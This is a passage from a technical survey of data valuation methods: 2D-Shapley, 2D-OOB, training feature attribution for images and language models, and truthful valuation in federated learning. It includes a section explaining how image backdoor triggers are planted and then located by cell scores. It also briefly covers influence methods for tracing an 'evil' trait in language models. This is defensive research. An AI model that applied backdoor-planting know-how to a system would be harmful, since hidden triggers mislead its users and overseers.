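Liu and colleagues explain the formula with areas. They start with the rectangle that includes both row i and column j, then subtract the rectangle without column j and the rectangle without row i. This removes the overlap of those two rectangles twice, so they add it back once. The remaining area is the corner where row i meets column j, which is the block. All four terms are utilities of complete tables, so an ordinary model can be trained for each.

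Bank 1's block is where region 1 meets the bank features. There are four possible situations before both arrive:

| Already present | Calculation | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 + 0 − 0 − 0 | 10 |
| Region 2 | 14 + 0 − 0 − 6 | 8 |
| Shop features | 16 + 0 − 4 − 0 | 12 |
| Region 2 and shop features | 24 + 8 − 10 − 14 | 8 |

The average is 9.5, which is bank 1's value. With n sample groups and m feature groups, the general formula is

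$$\psi_{ij}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus i}\;\sum_{F\subseteq M\setminus j}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\binom{m-1}{|F|}^{-1}M^{ij}(S,F).$$

Here N and M are the sets of all sample groups and all feature groups. The weight is the product of two ordinary Shapley weights, one for the rows and one for the columns. The same calculation for the other three blocks gives these values:

| | Bank features | Shop features | Total |
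|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Region 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 24 |

The row and column totals equal the Shapley values found earlier for the two regions and the two feature groups. Liu and colleagues prove that the block values in a row always sum to the Shapley value of those samples, and that the block values in a column always sum to the Shapley value of that feature group. Shop 2 now has a higher value than bank 2, as their standalone gains would suggest. Dividing each region's value in the ratio 14 to 10 had given bank 2 the larger share, 6.4 points against 4.6.

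### The axioms in two dimensions

Liu and colleagues adapt the four Shapley axioms to blocks and prove that only 2D-Shapley satisfies all of them. Linearity and efficiency carry over directly.

Under the new dummy axiom, a block whose marginal contribution is always the same number c has the value c. For example, if region 1 is always worth exactly 4 points more when the shop features are present, shop 1's value is 4. This can hold even if the worth of region 1 as a whole, and of the shop features as a whole, depends on what else is in the table.

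Symmetry now covers only separate reorderings of the rows and of the columns, so two blocks have equal values if their sample groups are interchangeable and their feature groups are too.

The theorem needs utility to be zero when there are no samples or no features. Otherwise the axioms can contradict one another. If utility is always 1, for example, every marginal contribution is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the dummy axiom gives every block a value of zero, but efficiency requires the values to sum to 1. Measuring utility as the gain over having no data avoids the problem.

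### Computing the values

An exact calculation needs the utility of every combination of sample groups and feature groups. If 25 contributors form a five-by-five grid, this takes 31 × 31 = 961 training runs. Treating the 25 blocks as separate players would take more than 33 million runs, so the grid makes exact values practical when there are few contributors.

Exact values for single cells are still impractical to compute. Liu and colleagues estimate that computing them for just 1,000 cells would take about 10^301 seconds. Their estimate appears to include every subset of the cells, whereas 2D-Shapley needs only the subsets that form complete rectangles. Even so, a table of about 71 rows and 14 columns has roughly 10^25 such rectangles.

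Their Monte Carlo algorithm samples random orders instead:

1. Put the rows in a random order and the columns in another random order.
2. Go through the grid one position at a time. At each position, train a model on all the rows and columns up to that point and record its utility.
3. Calculate the marginal contribution of the block at that position from the new utility and three that are already on record.
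4. Repeat with new orders and average the results.

If region 1 comes before region 2 and bank features come before shop features, the recorded utilities are 10 and 16 in the first row and 14 and 24 in the second. The credit is 10 for bank 1, 16 − 10 = 6 for shop 1, 14 − 10 = 4 for bank 2, and 24 + 10 − 16 − 14 = 4 for shop 2. In each pass, the credits add up to the full 24 points. Reusing the stored utilities cuts the training runs per block from four to one, but a table of 2,400 cells still needs 2,400 runs per pass. Liu and colleagues used 500 passes, and the values had converged by then.

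A block's value is also the average change in a sample group's Shapley value when a feature group becomes available, and the second algorithm uses this fact. In the example, region 1's Shapley value is 9 with only the bank features, 3 with only the shop features and 13 with both. The bank features raise it by 9 if they are added first and by 13 − 3 = 10 if they are added second, so the average is again 9.5.

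2D-Shapley can be computed using KNN-Shapley, which gives exact sample values for a nearest-neighbour model without any training. The algorithm adds the features in a random order, recomputes all the sample values after each addition, and assigns the change in each sample's value to that sample's cell for the new feature. Only the feature orders need sampling. Liu and colleagues give the computational complexity as P·T·m·n² log n for P feature orders, T test cases, m features and n samples, but one factor of n seems unnecessary because their pseudocode values all the samples together.

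They timed both algorithms on parts of a census dataset:

| Cells valued | Monte Carlo | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 280 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 10,000 | 52 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 100,000 | 7.3 hours | 88 seconds |

As with KNN-Shapley, the faster values are only a stand-in if the contributors want another kind of model.

### Experiments with cells and blocks

Most of the experiments treat each cell as a block. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues removed cells in order of value from three datasets, on census incomes, credit-card defaults and breast cancer. They removed a cell by replacing it with the average of the rest of its column, then retrained the model. Removing the cells 2D-Shapley valued lowest first improved performance by at least 2% on all three datasets, whereas with 1D-Shapley performance began to fall earlier. Removing the highest-valued cells first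 made performance drop quickly under 2D-Shapley, while 1D-Shapley did little better than a random order.

2D-Shapley was meant to avoid imputation such as replacing cells with averages, and none of its values come from a model trained on a table altered this way. Predicting the effect of these replacements is therefore a harder test of the values than it looks.

Experiments on two further datasets, on heart failure and wine, included a two-dimensional form of leave-one-out, which scores a cell only by its marginal contribution when everything else is present. It did no better than random removal, and sometimes did worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that this score stops being informative once other cells have been removed.

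To test whether 2D-Shapley values can locate errors, the researchers replaced 2% of the cells in the breast cancer data, about 50, with entries that are improbable for their columns. Inspecting the lowest-valued 5% of all cells found 90% of the errors. With 1D-Shapley, finding all the errors required inspecting more than 90% of the cells. The errors also widened the range of 2D-Shapley values among the unchanged cells, in both directions.

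The comparison somewhat favours 2D-Shapley. The 2D-Shapley values came from the nearest-neighbour algorithm, while the 1D-Shapley values came from decision trees retrained along random orders of thousands of cells. A single cell hardly changes such a model, so sampling noise may explain part of 1D-Shapley's failure.

Liu and colleagues also varied the share of planted errors from 1% to 15% and reported a very high detection rate within the first 200 cells inspected. At 15% there are more than 300 errors to find, so this cannot be literally true. In *2D-OOB*, Sun, Shen and Kwon (2024) tested the nearest-neighbour version on 12 datasets and had to inspect nearly 90% of the cells to find 90% of the planted errors. The breast cancer result may therefore be unusually good.

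A more realistic test imitated typing mistakes. In the age column of the census data, Liu and colleagues swapped 17 with 71, 18 with 81 and 19 with 91 in 15 cells. They then inspected cells in order of 2D-Shapley value and found 12 of the 15 (80%) within the first 1,800. With 1D-Shapley, they needed about four times as many inspections for a similar result.

The cell values in a row add up to the sample's value, so they can also help explain it. In the breast cancer data, one pair of patients had similar sample values and similar cell values. Another pair had similar sample values that came from quite different features. The sample values alone would not reveal this difference.

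In the last experiment, on payment, Liu and colleagues divided the credit-card data into blocks in several random ways and compared each block's value with the performance of a model trained on that block alone. Blocks with better standalone performance had higher values. Some agreement is inevitable, because the standalone gain is one of the marginal contributions averaged to give a block's value. For bank 1, it is the first of the four contributions and has a quarter of the weight. Standalone performance also ignores overlap between blocks, and accounting for that overlap is the main reason to use a Shapley value. Liu and colleagues report no corresponding result for 1D-Shapley, so the experiment does not show that 2D-Shapley is the better basis for payment.

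### Interaction or removal?

Game theorists already use the four-term difference to measure how two players interact. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls it the marginal interaction of a set of players in the presence of others. According to *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a positive result means that the two players complement each other, and a negative result means that they are redundant. In the credit example, the players are region 1 and the bank features, and bank 1's value measures how much more each is worth when the other is present.

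The Shapley interaction index, the usual way to average these differences, treats the two regions and the two feature groups as four players in one game. It gives bank 1 a score of 9.3, and the scores for the four blocks sum to 23.3. 2D-Shapley uses slightly different weights to average the same differences, so that the four scores sum to 24.

The interaction between a row and a column can differ from the effect of removing the block where they meet. No entry in the table h comes from a model trained on three blocks. Suppose a method that tolerates gaps could train a model on the blocks of shop 1, bank 2 and shop 2, and that this model gained 25 points, one more than a model trained on all four blocks. Bank 1's data would then slightly harm the federation, but the table h would not change, so bank 1's value would still be 9.5.

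2D-Shapley in fact equals the ordinary Shapley value of the flattened blocks if the six incomplete tables have particular utilities. This follows from the proof of the theorem, which breaks any utility down into amounts that depend on having a particular complete rectangle, and shares each amount equally among the blocks in that rectangle. The ordinary Shapley value does the same if an incomplete table earns the amounts for all the complete rectangles inside it. In the example, the implied utilities are as follows:

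| Blocks present | Implied utility |
|---|---|
| Bank 1 and shop 2 | 18 |
| Shop 1 and bank 2 | 10 |
| All except bank 1 | 16 |
| All except shop 1 | 22 |
| All except bank 2 | 22 |
| All except shop 2 | 20 |

So 2D-Shapley still fills gaps, but with missing utilities instead of missing entries. Some of the utilities it fills in are hard to believe. Bank 1 and shop 2 have no customers or features in common, so the formula adds their standalone gains of 10 and 8 to get 18, which is more than the 16 points from region 1's complete records. If any one block were enough to gain 10 points and further blocks added nothing, the implied utility of a diagonal pair would be 20, twice that of the full table.

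The equivalence also weakens the objection to ordinary symmetry. That axiom requires only that a block's value not depend on its number in the list. It does not require temperature and humidity blocks to have equal values, or allow readings to be moved into the wrong column. 2D-Shapley satisfies the ordinary axiom too, because it is a Shapley value of flattened blocks. The real obstacle is that removing a block leaves a hole in the table.

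There is still a good case for the formula, because someone has to assign utilities to incomplete tables, and contributors may find it easier to agree on a fixed rule than on an imputation method. Naggita and LaChance found that the imputation method could change the order of sample values. The rule also guarantees that block values agree with row and column values, which neither version of flattening did in the example. But a federation that wants to know what it would lose if bank 1 withdrew should train a model on the other three blocks, filling the gap as it would in practice.

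### Blocks that do not fit a grid

2D-Shapley requires a regular grid, in which every sample group is divided into the same feature groups and each block has one supplier. Real federations often don't fit this grid. *Effective and Efficient Federated Tree Learning on Hybrid Data* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a payment network trying to detect suspicious transactions. The network has its own features for every transaction, while each bank has account details only for its own customers. In *A Hybrid Federated Kernel Regularized Least Squares Algorithm* (2024), two hospitals hold clinical data on different patients, and three centres hold different molecular measurements of those patients.

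An analyst could make such data fit a grid by cutting the larger blocks into smaller ones. The analyst would cut the payment network's data along the boundaries between the banks' customers, and the network would receive the sum of its pieces' values. However, cutting a block can change what its owner earns, just as entering a sample twice can. Suppose two suppliers' data duplicate each other, and each half of one supplier's data is as useful as the whole. Cutting that supplier's block in half raises the supplier's share from a half to two thirds.

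Cutting does not help if part of the table is missing. The bank in China and the online shop in the United States fill only two opposite corners of their table, so there is no complete table to train on and therefore no utility for 2D-Shapley to divide.

Liu and colleagues left irregular blocks to future work, and little has appeared since. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) still cites 2D-Shapley as the proposal for fragmented sources, and the recent theory by Tamine and colleagues is about contributors who hold whole samples. Research on hybrid federated learning, where contributors differ in both samples and features, is mostly about training models. *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) calls this hybrid setting the most general and challenging. Some of the methods also need a regular grid; *Federated Automated Feature Engineering* (2024), for example, requires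 every sample to be divided among the contributors in the same way.

Other training methods, such as Li and colleagues' HybridTree, accept irregular data. HybridTree builds decision trees in layers. The payment network, which holds the labels, trains the upper layers on its own features. It then sends encrypted gradients to the banks, and each bank adds lower layers for its own customers' transactions. This works because a bank's knowledge is often a simple rule, such as that a transaction from a closed account is suspicious. In a test on synthetic payment data, one such rule appeared in over 90% of the trees. HybridTree was about as accurate as training on pooled data and up to eight times as fast as the alternatives.

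Valdeira, Wang and Chi (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference*, train neural networks on samples that may be missing any combination of feature blocks. They report a 19.3% improvement in accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, when each of four feature blocks had a 50% chance of being available. *Multimodal Federated Learning under Dual-Axis Modality Missingness* (2026) deals with contributors that lack a whole type of data, such as images, and also have gaps in individual samples.

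With methods like these, an analyst could train with and without one contributor's block, despite the hole its removal leaves, and observe the difference directly, though the result would hold only for that training method. *Towards Multi-modal Transformers in Federated Learning* (2024) provides a small example, valuing one group of contributors that hold only images and another that hold only text. Its model can learn from either type of data, so the study could measure performance with neither group, with each group alone and with both. The Shapley values were 4.74 for the image group and 6.14 for the text group.

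This took only four measurements because there were two players. For 25 separate contributors, the exact calculation would need the 33 million training runs that a grid avoids, so the analyst would have to estimate the values from a sample of those runs. *Communication-Efficient Multimodal Federated Learning* (2024) also computes a Shapley value for each type of data each contributor holds, but only from that data's effect on the contributor's own predictions. It uses the values to decide which parts of the model to upload, and they do not measure what a block adds to the federation.

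### Who supplies the labels

2D-Shapley gives no credit to the firm that labels the data. Liu and colleagues suggest valuing labels too, by setting the utility to zero unless the data include both features and labels, but they leave the details to future work. Jia and colleagues had used a similar approach to extend KNN-Shapley to analysts who supply the computation.

Treat the labels as a third column, and assume that a model needs them and at least one of the two feature groups. The 24 points are then divided as follows, with rounded entries:

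| | Bank features | Shop features | Labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 4.83 | 1.83 | 6.33 | 13 |
| Region 2 | 2.17 | 3.17 | 5.67 | 11 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 12 | 24 |

The labels receive half of the total because the other data has no value without them. If the banks supply the labels for their own regions, rather than the labels being freely available, bank 1's share rises from 9.5 to 11.2 points, bank 2's rises from 4.5 to 7.8, and the two shops' combined share falls from 10 to 5.

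## Valuing single cells: 2D-OOB and training feature attribution

2D-Shapley can value blocks as small as a single cell, but it then needs thousands of retrained models or a nearest-neighbour model as a substitute. Two other methods need less computation but give up the Shapley axioms. 2D-OOB (Sun and colleagues) uses a single random forest to score the quality of every cell in a table. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) applies training feature attribution to images, to find which parts of a training image affect one particular prediction.

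### Scoring cells with a random forest

Data-OOB scores a sample by how often the trees that never saw it predict its label. In 2D-OOB, each tree also gets only a random selection of the features. A cell's score is the accuracy on its sample of the trees that never saw the sample but used the feature:

$$\psi_{ij}=\frac{1}{|O_{ij}|}\sum_{b\in O_{ij}}a_{bi}.$$

Here O_ij is the set of trees trained without sample i and with feature j, and a_bi is 1 if tree b predicts sample i's label correctly and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues trained 1,000 trees and usually gave each tree half of the features, so each score is an average over about 184 trees.

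Suppose a clerk mistypes the income of a customer who repaid a loan. Each tree uses two of the three features, and 60 trees were trained without this customer's data.

| Features used | Trees | Trees that predict "repaid" |
|---|---|---|
| Age and income | 20 | 4 |
| Age and purchases | 20 | 18 |
| Income and purchases | 20 | 8 |

Of the 40 trees that use income, 12 are right, so the income cell scores 0.30. Age scores 22/40 = 0.55 and purchases 26/40 = 0.65. Income correctly gets the lowest score, but its wrong value also lowers the other two scores, because half of the trees that use age, and half of those that use purchases, also use income.

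The three scores average 0.5, which is the share of all 60 trees that predict the customer's label. They do not add up to the model's performance or to any other total worth dividing among the cells. For example, if trees that use a column of random numbers are right 75% of the time because of their other features, the column's cells score 0.75 on average, whereas the Shapley value of a useless column is zero. Sun and colleagues mention data markets in which different sellers supply the cells of one row, but a seller paid according to these scores could earn money by supplying random numbers.

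A cell's score also depends heavily on its row. If a customer's label is wrong, most trees predict a different label whichever features they use, so all the customer's cells score low even if their values are correct. An analyst could adjust for this by comparing trees with and without the feature. In the example, accuracy is 0.30 with income and 0.90 without it, a difference of −0.60. The differences for age and purchases are +0.15 and +0.45. This comparison would be closer to a marginal contribution, and a random column would score about zero.

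### Finding and repairing wrong cells

Sun and colleagues planted errors in 1,000 samples from each of 12 datasets, which had 6 to 166 features. They picked 20% of the rows at random and replaced 20% of the cells in each with extreme values, which made 4% of all cells wrong. They then inspected the cells from the lowest score upwards and plotted the share of errors found against the share of cells inspected. The area under this curve (AUC) is 0.5 for a random order and close to 1 for a perfect one.

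| Average over 12 datasets | 2D-OOB | 2D-Shapley with nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, 4% of cells wrong | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| AUC, 25% of cells wrong | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Time, 4% of cells wrong | 6.8 seconds | 1,637 seconds |

2D-OOB had the higher AUC on every dataset. Its average AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 when Sun and colleagues varied the number of trees or the share of features per tree, or replaced the trees with logistic regressions or small neural networks.

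The 2D-OOB paper also states that inspecting 30% of the cells was enough to find over 90% of the errors on every dataset. This is hard to reconcile with its table. If errors become rarer as the inspection proceeds, the claim implies an AUC of at least 0.80 on every dataset, but four of the 12 fall below that, including the credit-card data at 0.72.

In these tests too, the scores combined accuracy with another term, for how close a sample's features are to the average for its class. Sun and colleagues added this term to improve performance. An extreme value lowers it whether or not the value changes any prediction, and the planted errors were all extreme values. The paper gives no results without the term, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the out-of-bag trees. Errors that look ordinary, such as an age of 34 entered as 43, would be a harder test.

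An alternative is to value the samples first and then divide each sample's value among its features. Sun and colleagues tried this by computing Data-OOB scores, training a model to predict them from the features and label, and applying SHAP to that model. The average AUC was 0.72, better than the nearest-neighbour values but well below 2D-OOB. They suggest that treating the two stages separately loses accuracy. One likely reason is that SHAP explains the second model, which may not have learned why an unusual sample scored badly. Part of the gap may also come from the distance term, which the paper does not mention adding to the two-stage scores.

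As a practical test, Sun and colleagues restored the true values of the lowest-scoring cells a few at a time and retrained a logistic regression after each step. Accuracy rose steadily when they followed the 2D-OOB order, but there was no comparable improvement with the nearest-neighbour order. Restoring a cell that was already correct changes nothing, so this largely repeats the detection test. They also replaced low-scoring cells with column averages, as someone without the true values would have to do. 2D-OOB still did better, even though this method overwrites good data when a correct cell is flagged by mistake.

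An analyst who only wants to rank samples loses little accuracy by scoring cells and averaging the scores in each row. With 10% of the labels flipped, the area under the precision–recall curve for finding the wrong labels was 0.71 for these averages, 0.73 for Data-OOB and 0.47 for Data Shapley. A random order would score about 0.1.

### Why a harmful trigger gets a high score

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, or trigger, to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained model then assigns that label to any image with the trigger. Data-OOB can at most identify the altered images, while cell scores may also locate the trigger within them.

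Sun and colleagues tested this on five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. In one pair, they placed a small square in the lower right corner of 15% of the bird images and relabelled these as cats. They reduced each image to 256 cells and gave each tree a quarter of them. A tree that uses the corner cells can learn to associate the square with "cat" and so predict the false label of an altered bird it was not trained on. A tree without those cells is more likely to predict "bird". The cells containing the square score highest because the score measures agreement with the recorded label.

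The search therefore has to start from the highest scores, rather than the lowest as it did for typing errors. 2D-OOB had an average AUC of 0.95 over the five pairs and two kinds of trigger, compared with 0.83 for the nearest-neighbour version of 2D-Shapley.

This test assumes the analyst already knows which images are altered, because it ranks cells only within those images. In an unaltered cat image, the highest-scoring cells might show the ears. A high score means a cell is associated with correct predictions of the recorded label, and the analyst must check separately whether the label is true and the pattern legitimate.

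### Tracing a prediction to part of a training image

2D-OOB gives each cell one score, however many questions people have about the model. Someone who wants to know why a model took a particular sheep for a dog needs a score that depends on that test image. Bacha and George start with a score that links one training image to one test image, then calculate how it responds to each pixel of the training image:

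1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters for the test image, and again for the training image.
2. Take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If it is positive, a small training step on the training image should also reduce the loss on the test image. If it is negative, the step should increase that loss.
3. Calculate how much the cosine would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly. The results form a map of the image.
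4. Repeat step 3 for about 50 copies of the training image with random noise added, and average the maps to make them smoother.

In symbols, the score and the map are

$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}},\hat\theta),\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\big),\qquad \text{map}=\nabla_{x_{\text{train}}}S.$$

None of this requires retraining. Koh and Liang had already differentiated their influence function with respect to training pixels, but they used the result to design attacks. Bacha and George also tried influence functions, which tended to select odd images with a high loss, while the cosine selected images that looked like the test image. This is partly why they prefer the cosine, though visual resemblance does not prove that an image influenced the prediction.

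To show what such a method should find, they use ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but only one training sample contains any information about x₂. The contribution of feature k of sample i to the prediction for a test case x* is

$$y_i\,x_{ik}\,(Ax_*)_k,\qquad A=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

where X is the table of training features, and the contributions sum to the prediction. Take λ = 1 and a test case with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3. The model predicts 2.4, somewhat less than the true 3 because of the penalty.

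| Training sample | x₁ | x₂ | y | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.4 |

One cell accounts for the whole prediction. A method that scored only samples would correctly pick sample 3 but would not show which of its features mattered.

However, the method for images would not find this cell. The loss gradients of sample 3 and the test case point in the same direction, so their cosine is at its maximum of 1. At a maximum, a small change in either feature has no first-order effect, so both features of sample 3 would score zero. The ridge example divides a prediction into contributions, while the image method measures sensitivity to small changes, and a cell can contribute a lot even when small changes to it have little effect. The example illustrates the aim, but validating the image method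 requires experimental evidence.

### Testing the maps

In their main test, Bacha and George mask training images and train the network for only one extra step, though they describe this as retraining. They first trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images. For each of 50 test images, they selected the 20 held-out images with the highest cosine and computed their maps. They kept a share of each held-out image's pixels, either those the map scored highest or random ones, and replaced the rest with the dataset average. They then trained the network for one step on the masked image and measured the change in the test image's loss.

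| Pixels kept | Change in loss, random pixels | Change in loss, top pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

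The top pixels reduced the loss more than random ones at every level up to 60%, so the maps contain some information about which pixels matter. But the top 10% of pixels produced 72% of the full image's benefit, while the top 30% produced only 19%. Adding the next most useful pixels should not undo most of the gain. The masking itself probably has a large effect, because masked images look very different from the photographs the network was trained on.

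Random pixels are also a weak baseline. They rarely show a recognisable object, so any map that kept a connected region might do better. A map computed for a different test image would have been a better comparison, because it would test whether the method finds the pixels that matter for this prediction. The intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat the 1,000 pairs as independent although each test image appears in 20 of them. The held-out images were not used to train the network, so the test shows what the network could still learn from them, not which parts of earlier training images led to the existing prediction.

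There is some visual evidence that the maps depend on the test image. For one training image that contained both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image was labelled "person" and the dog when it was labelled "dog".

### Two debugging cases

Bacha and George first examined an image of a sheep that a network had classified as a dog. They looked for the training images with the most negative cosine, which should be the most harmful to the correct answer. One showed a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep. Another showed a dog and a sheep together, and its map highlighted the dog. Without the map, an analyst might have wondered why an image containing a sheep would make the network worse at recognising sheep.

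In the second case, they trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep images. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without one as cows. Grad-CAM, which highlights the important regions of a test image, highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the square because the test image did not contain one. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their maps highlighted the square.

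In a follow-up experiment, Bacha and George varied how common the shortcut was by adding a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a three-class dataset. They then tested the networks on ships with the same square. As the square became more common among the dogs, the networks classified more of these ships as dogs, and a larger share of the highest-scoring pixels in the most harmful training images fell inside the square. This is better evidence than the individual pictures, although the researchers knew where to look. Someone searching for an unknown shortcut would have to notice the same pattern across many maps.

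2D-OOB would probably give the red square high scores too, since trees that use the corner would predict "sheep" for the altered images. But its trees treat each pixel position as a feature with the same meaning in every image, which suits a square that is always in the same corner, or a column of incomes, better than a dog that can appear anywhere. For cleaning tabular data, 2D-OOB's single set of scores is also more convenient than a separate map for every pair of training and test images.

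### Words and sentences in language models

Researchers began scoring parts of training samples earlier for text. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, introduced the term "training-feature attribution" for text classifiers. They planted misleading clues in film reviews, such as first names that appeared only in positive training reviews, and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified 3.7% of the clues when they saw influential training reviews, 31.6% when they saw the important words of the test review, and 47.0% when they saw the important words of influential training reviews. The study was small, but it suggests that a list of influential samples helps people little if they have to guess what the samples have in common.

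Results vary widely with the choice of method. In another test, a classifier relied on numerical ratings, such as "8/10", in the text of reviews. A rating was among the top five words for 48% to 99% of test reviews, depending on how Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined the two kinds of attribution. When they highlighted words in the test review alone, the figure was 64% or 78%.

Large language models learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The gradient for a training passage is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, so the passage's influence can be divided exactly among them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) did this for a model with 52 billion parameters, but warns that a token's share is not the effect of removing it, because each token's gradient depends on the rest of the passage. A model may also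 gather information from a whole sentence at a punctuation mark, which then appears influential. When influential tokens are highlighted, the highlight falls on the token before the one being predicted. In "President George Washington", "President" is highlighted when "George" is what matters.

Later methods divide training data into tokens or sentences instead of cells. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) measures the influence of each training token on each output token, rather than on the whole output. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, score a sentence by deleting it from a worked solution and recalculating the solution's influence, without retraining. Sentences exploring another approach after the right answer helped with both mathematics and programming, although other researchers had regarded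 them as wasted effort. The most influential tokens were logical connecting words for mathematics and syntax markers for programming.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model, one to make a given output more likely and the other to make it less likely. The training tokens whose probabilities differ most between the copies get the highest scores. In one example, a small model wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome", and the method highlighted the same phrase in a training article. When Berdoz and colleagues removed whole passages selected by the method and retrained the model, the loss on four test outputs rose more than when competing methods selected the passages. They did not test individual tokens this way, and they state that the causal role of the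 highlighted tokens is unproven.

For image generators, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares patches of training images with regions of a generated image. It uses only the images, not the model, so it cannot reveal differences between two models trained on the same data.

Pixels and tokens may be too small to explain what a model learned from a sample. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups training samples by features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable topics and patterns. It also measures influence on a direction in the model's activity that represents a trait such as "evil", rather than on the exact words of one answer. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, ordinary influence functions picked out samples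 on topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while the new method picked out samples on criminality and conspiracy theories. Retraining without the groups that the new method ranked highest reduced the trait more than retraining without those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. But the topics came from a different language model, so they describe what the influential texts are about and may not match what the trained model learned from them.

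The closest parallel to cell repair in language models is an experiment by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They wanted four models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, each an instruction and a response. The team deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote only the responses, and retrained the models each time. Deletion and extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the responses as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as answers made them decline less often.

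Rewriting examples has an obvious advantage over deleting them because it adds direct examples of the desired behaviour. Rewriting randomly chosen examples is a more informative comparison, and it had a much smaller effect. Influence functions were therefore useful for choosing which examples to edit, even though they did not reliably predict the effect of removing them. Because a method can pass a repair test and fail a removal test, someone who plans to correct data rather than delete it should check the scores by making corrections.

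## Valuation when contributors keep data private or misreport it

Shapley valuation assumes that one honest party can train and test a model on every subset of the data. In a federation, the contributors hold the data, so they take part in each training run and can supply different data each time. They may also want to hide their individual updates from the server. The final values can also reveal something about other people's data.

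### Why misreporting can pay

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies contributors that each hold several blocks of data and receive a value for every block. After the final model has been trained, the contributors retrain on subsets of the blocks only to calculate these values. The server never sees the raw data, so it cannot easily check that a contributor behaves the same way in every subset.

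Behaving differently can pay because a contributor's total value is a weighted sum of utilities,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\beta_i(S)\,U(S),$$

and some of the weights β are negative. Suppose a bank supplies age and income, a shop supplies purchases, and each block adds 6 points of accuracy whatever else is present. The bank's Shapley value is 12 and the shop's is 6. These are the weights in the bank's value:

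| Blocks used | Utility | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 | 1/6 |
| Income | 6 | 1/6 |
| Purchases | 6 | −1/3 |
| Age and income | 12 | 1/3 |
| Age and purchases | 12 | −1/6 |
| Income and purchases | 12 | −1/6 |
| All three | 18 | 2/3 |

The bank helps train the models on "age and purchases" and on "income and purchases", but it benefits if they perform badly, because its block that is missing from each one then looks more valuable. If their utility fell from 12 to 6, the bank's value would rise to 14 and the shop's would fall to 4, with no change in the final model.

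Zheng and colleagues tested this with three contributors and 11 or 12 blocks. In each of 90 runs, one randomly chosen contributor misreported. The contributors were rental companies with apartments in different regions in the horizontal test, and finance companies with different features of the same customers in the vertical test. The third test split the data both ways, among medical institutions with different patients and partly different medical tests. The table shows how much the misreporting contributor's value rose.

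| Method | Samples split | Features split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Data Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out figures are so high partly because leave-one-out values under honest reporting are close to zero. The largest is a factor of about 530, well short of the "four orders of magnitude" that the paper reports. Under the Shapley value, the other contributors lose exactly what the one who misreports gains. When the data were split both ways, the other contributors' combined value fell by 106%, to below zero.

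Misreporting also led the server to choose worse data. When it kept only the two rental blocks with the highest Shapley values, the resulting model was 83.5% accurate, compared with 89.9% under honest reporting.

In the second and third tests, the contributor could only make models worse, so Beta Shapley's zeros do not show that it is safe in general. The third test also avoids the missing-block problem that 2D-Shapley was designed for, because the institutions combined separate networks into an ensemble, which does not need one complete table.

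### What truthfulness requires

Zheng and colleagues call a valuation truthful if every contributor expects honest behaviour to give it the highest value and the others the lowest combined value. For linear methods, this places two conditions on the subsets in which a contributor takes part:

- If a subset contains only some of the contributor's data, its utility must not affect the contributor's total or the others' combined total.
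- If a subset contains all the contributor's data, a higher utility must never lower the contributor's total or raise the others' combined total.

The contributor then has no reason to make any model worse. The argument depends on each contributor believing that its complete, genuine dataset produces the best model it can help to train.

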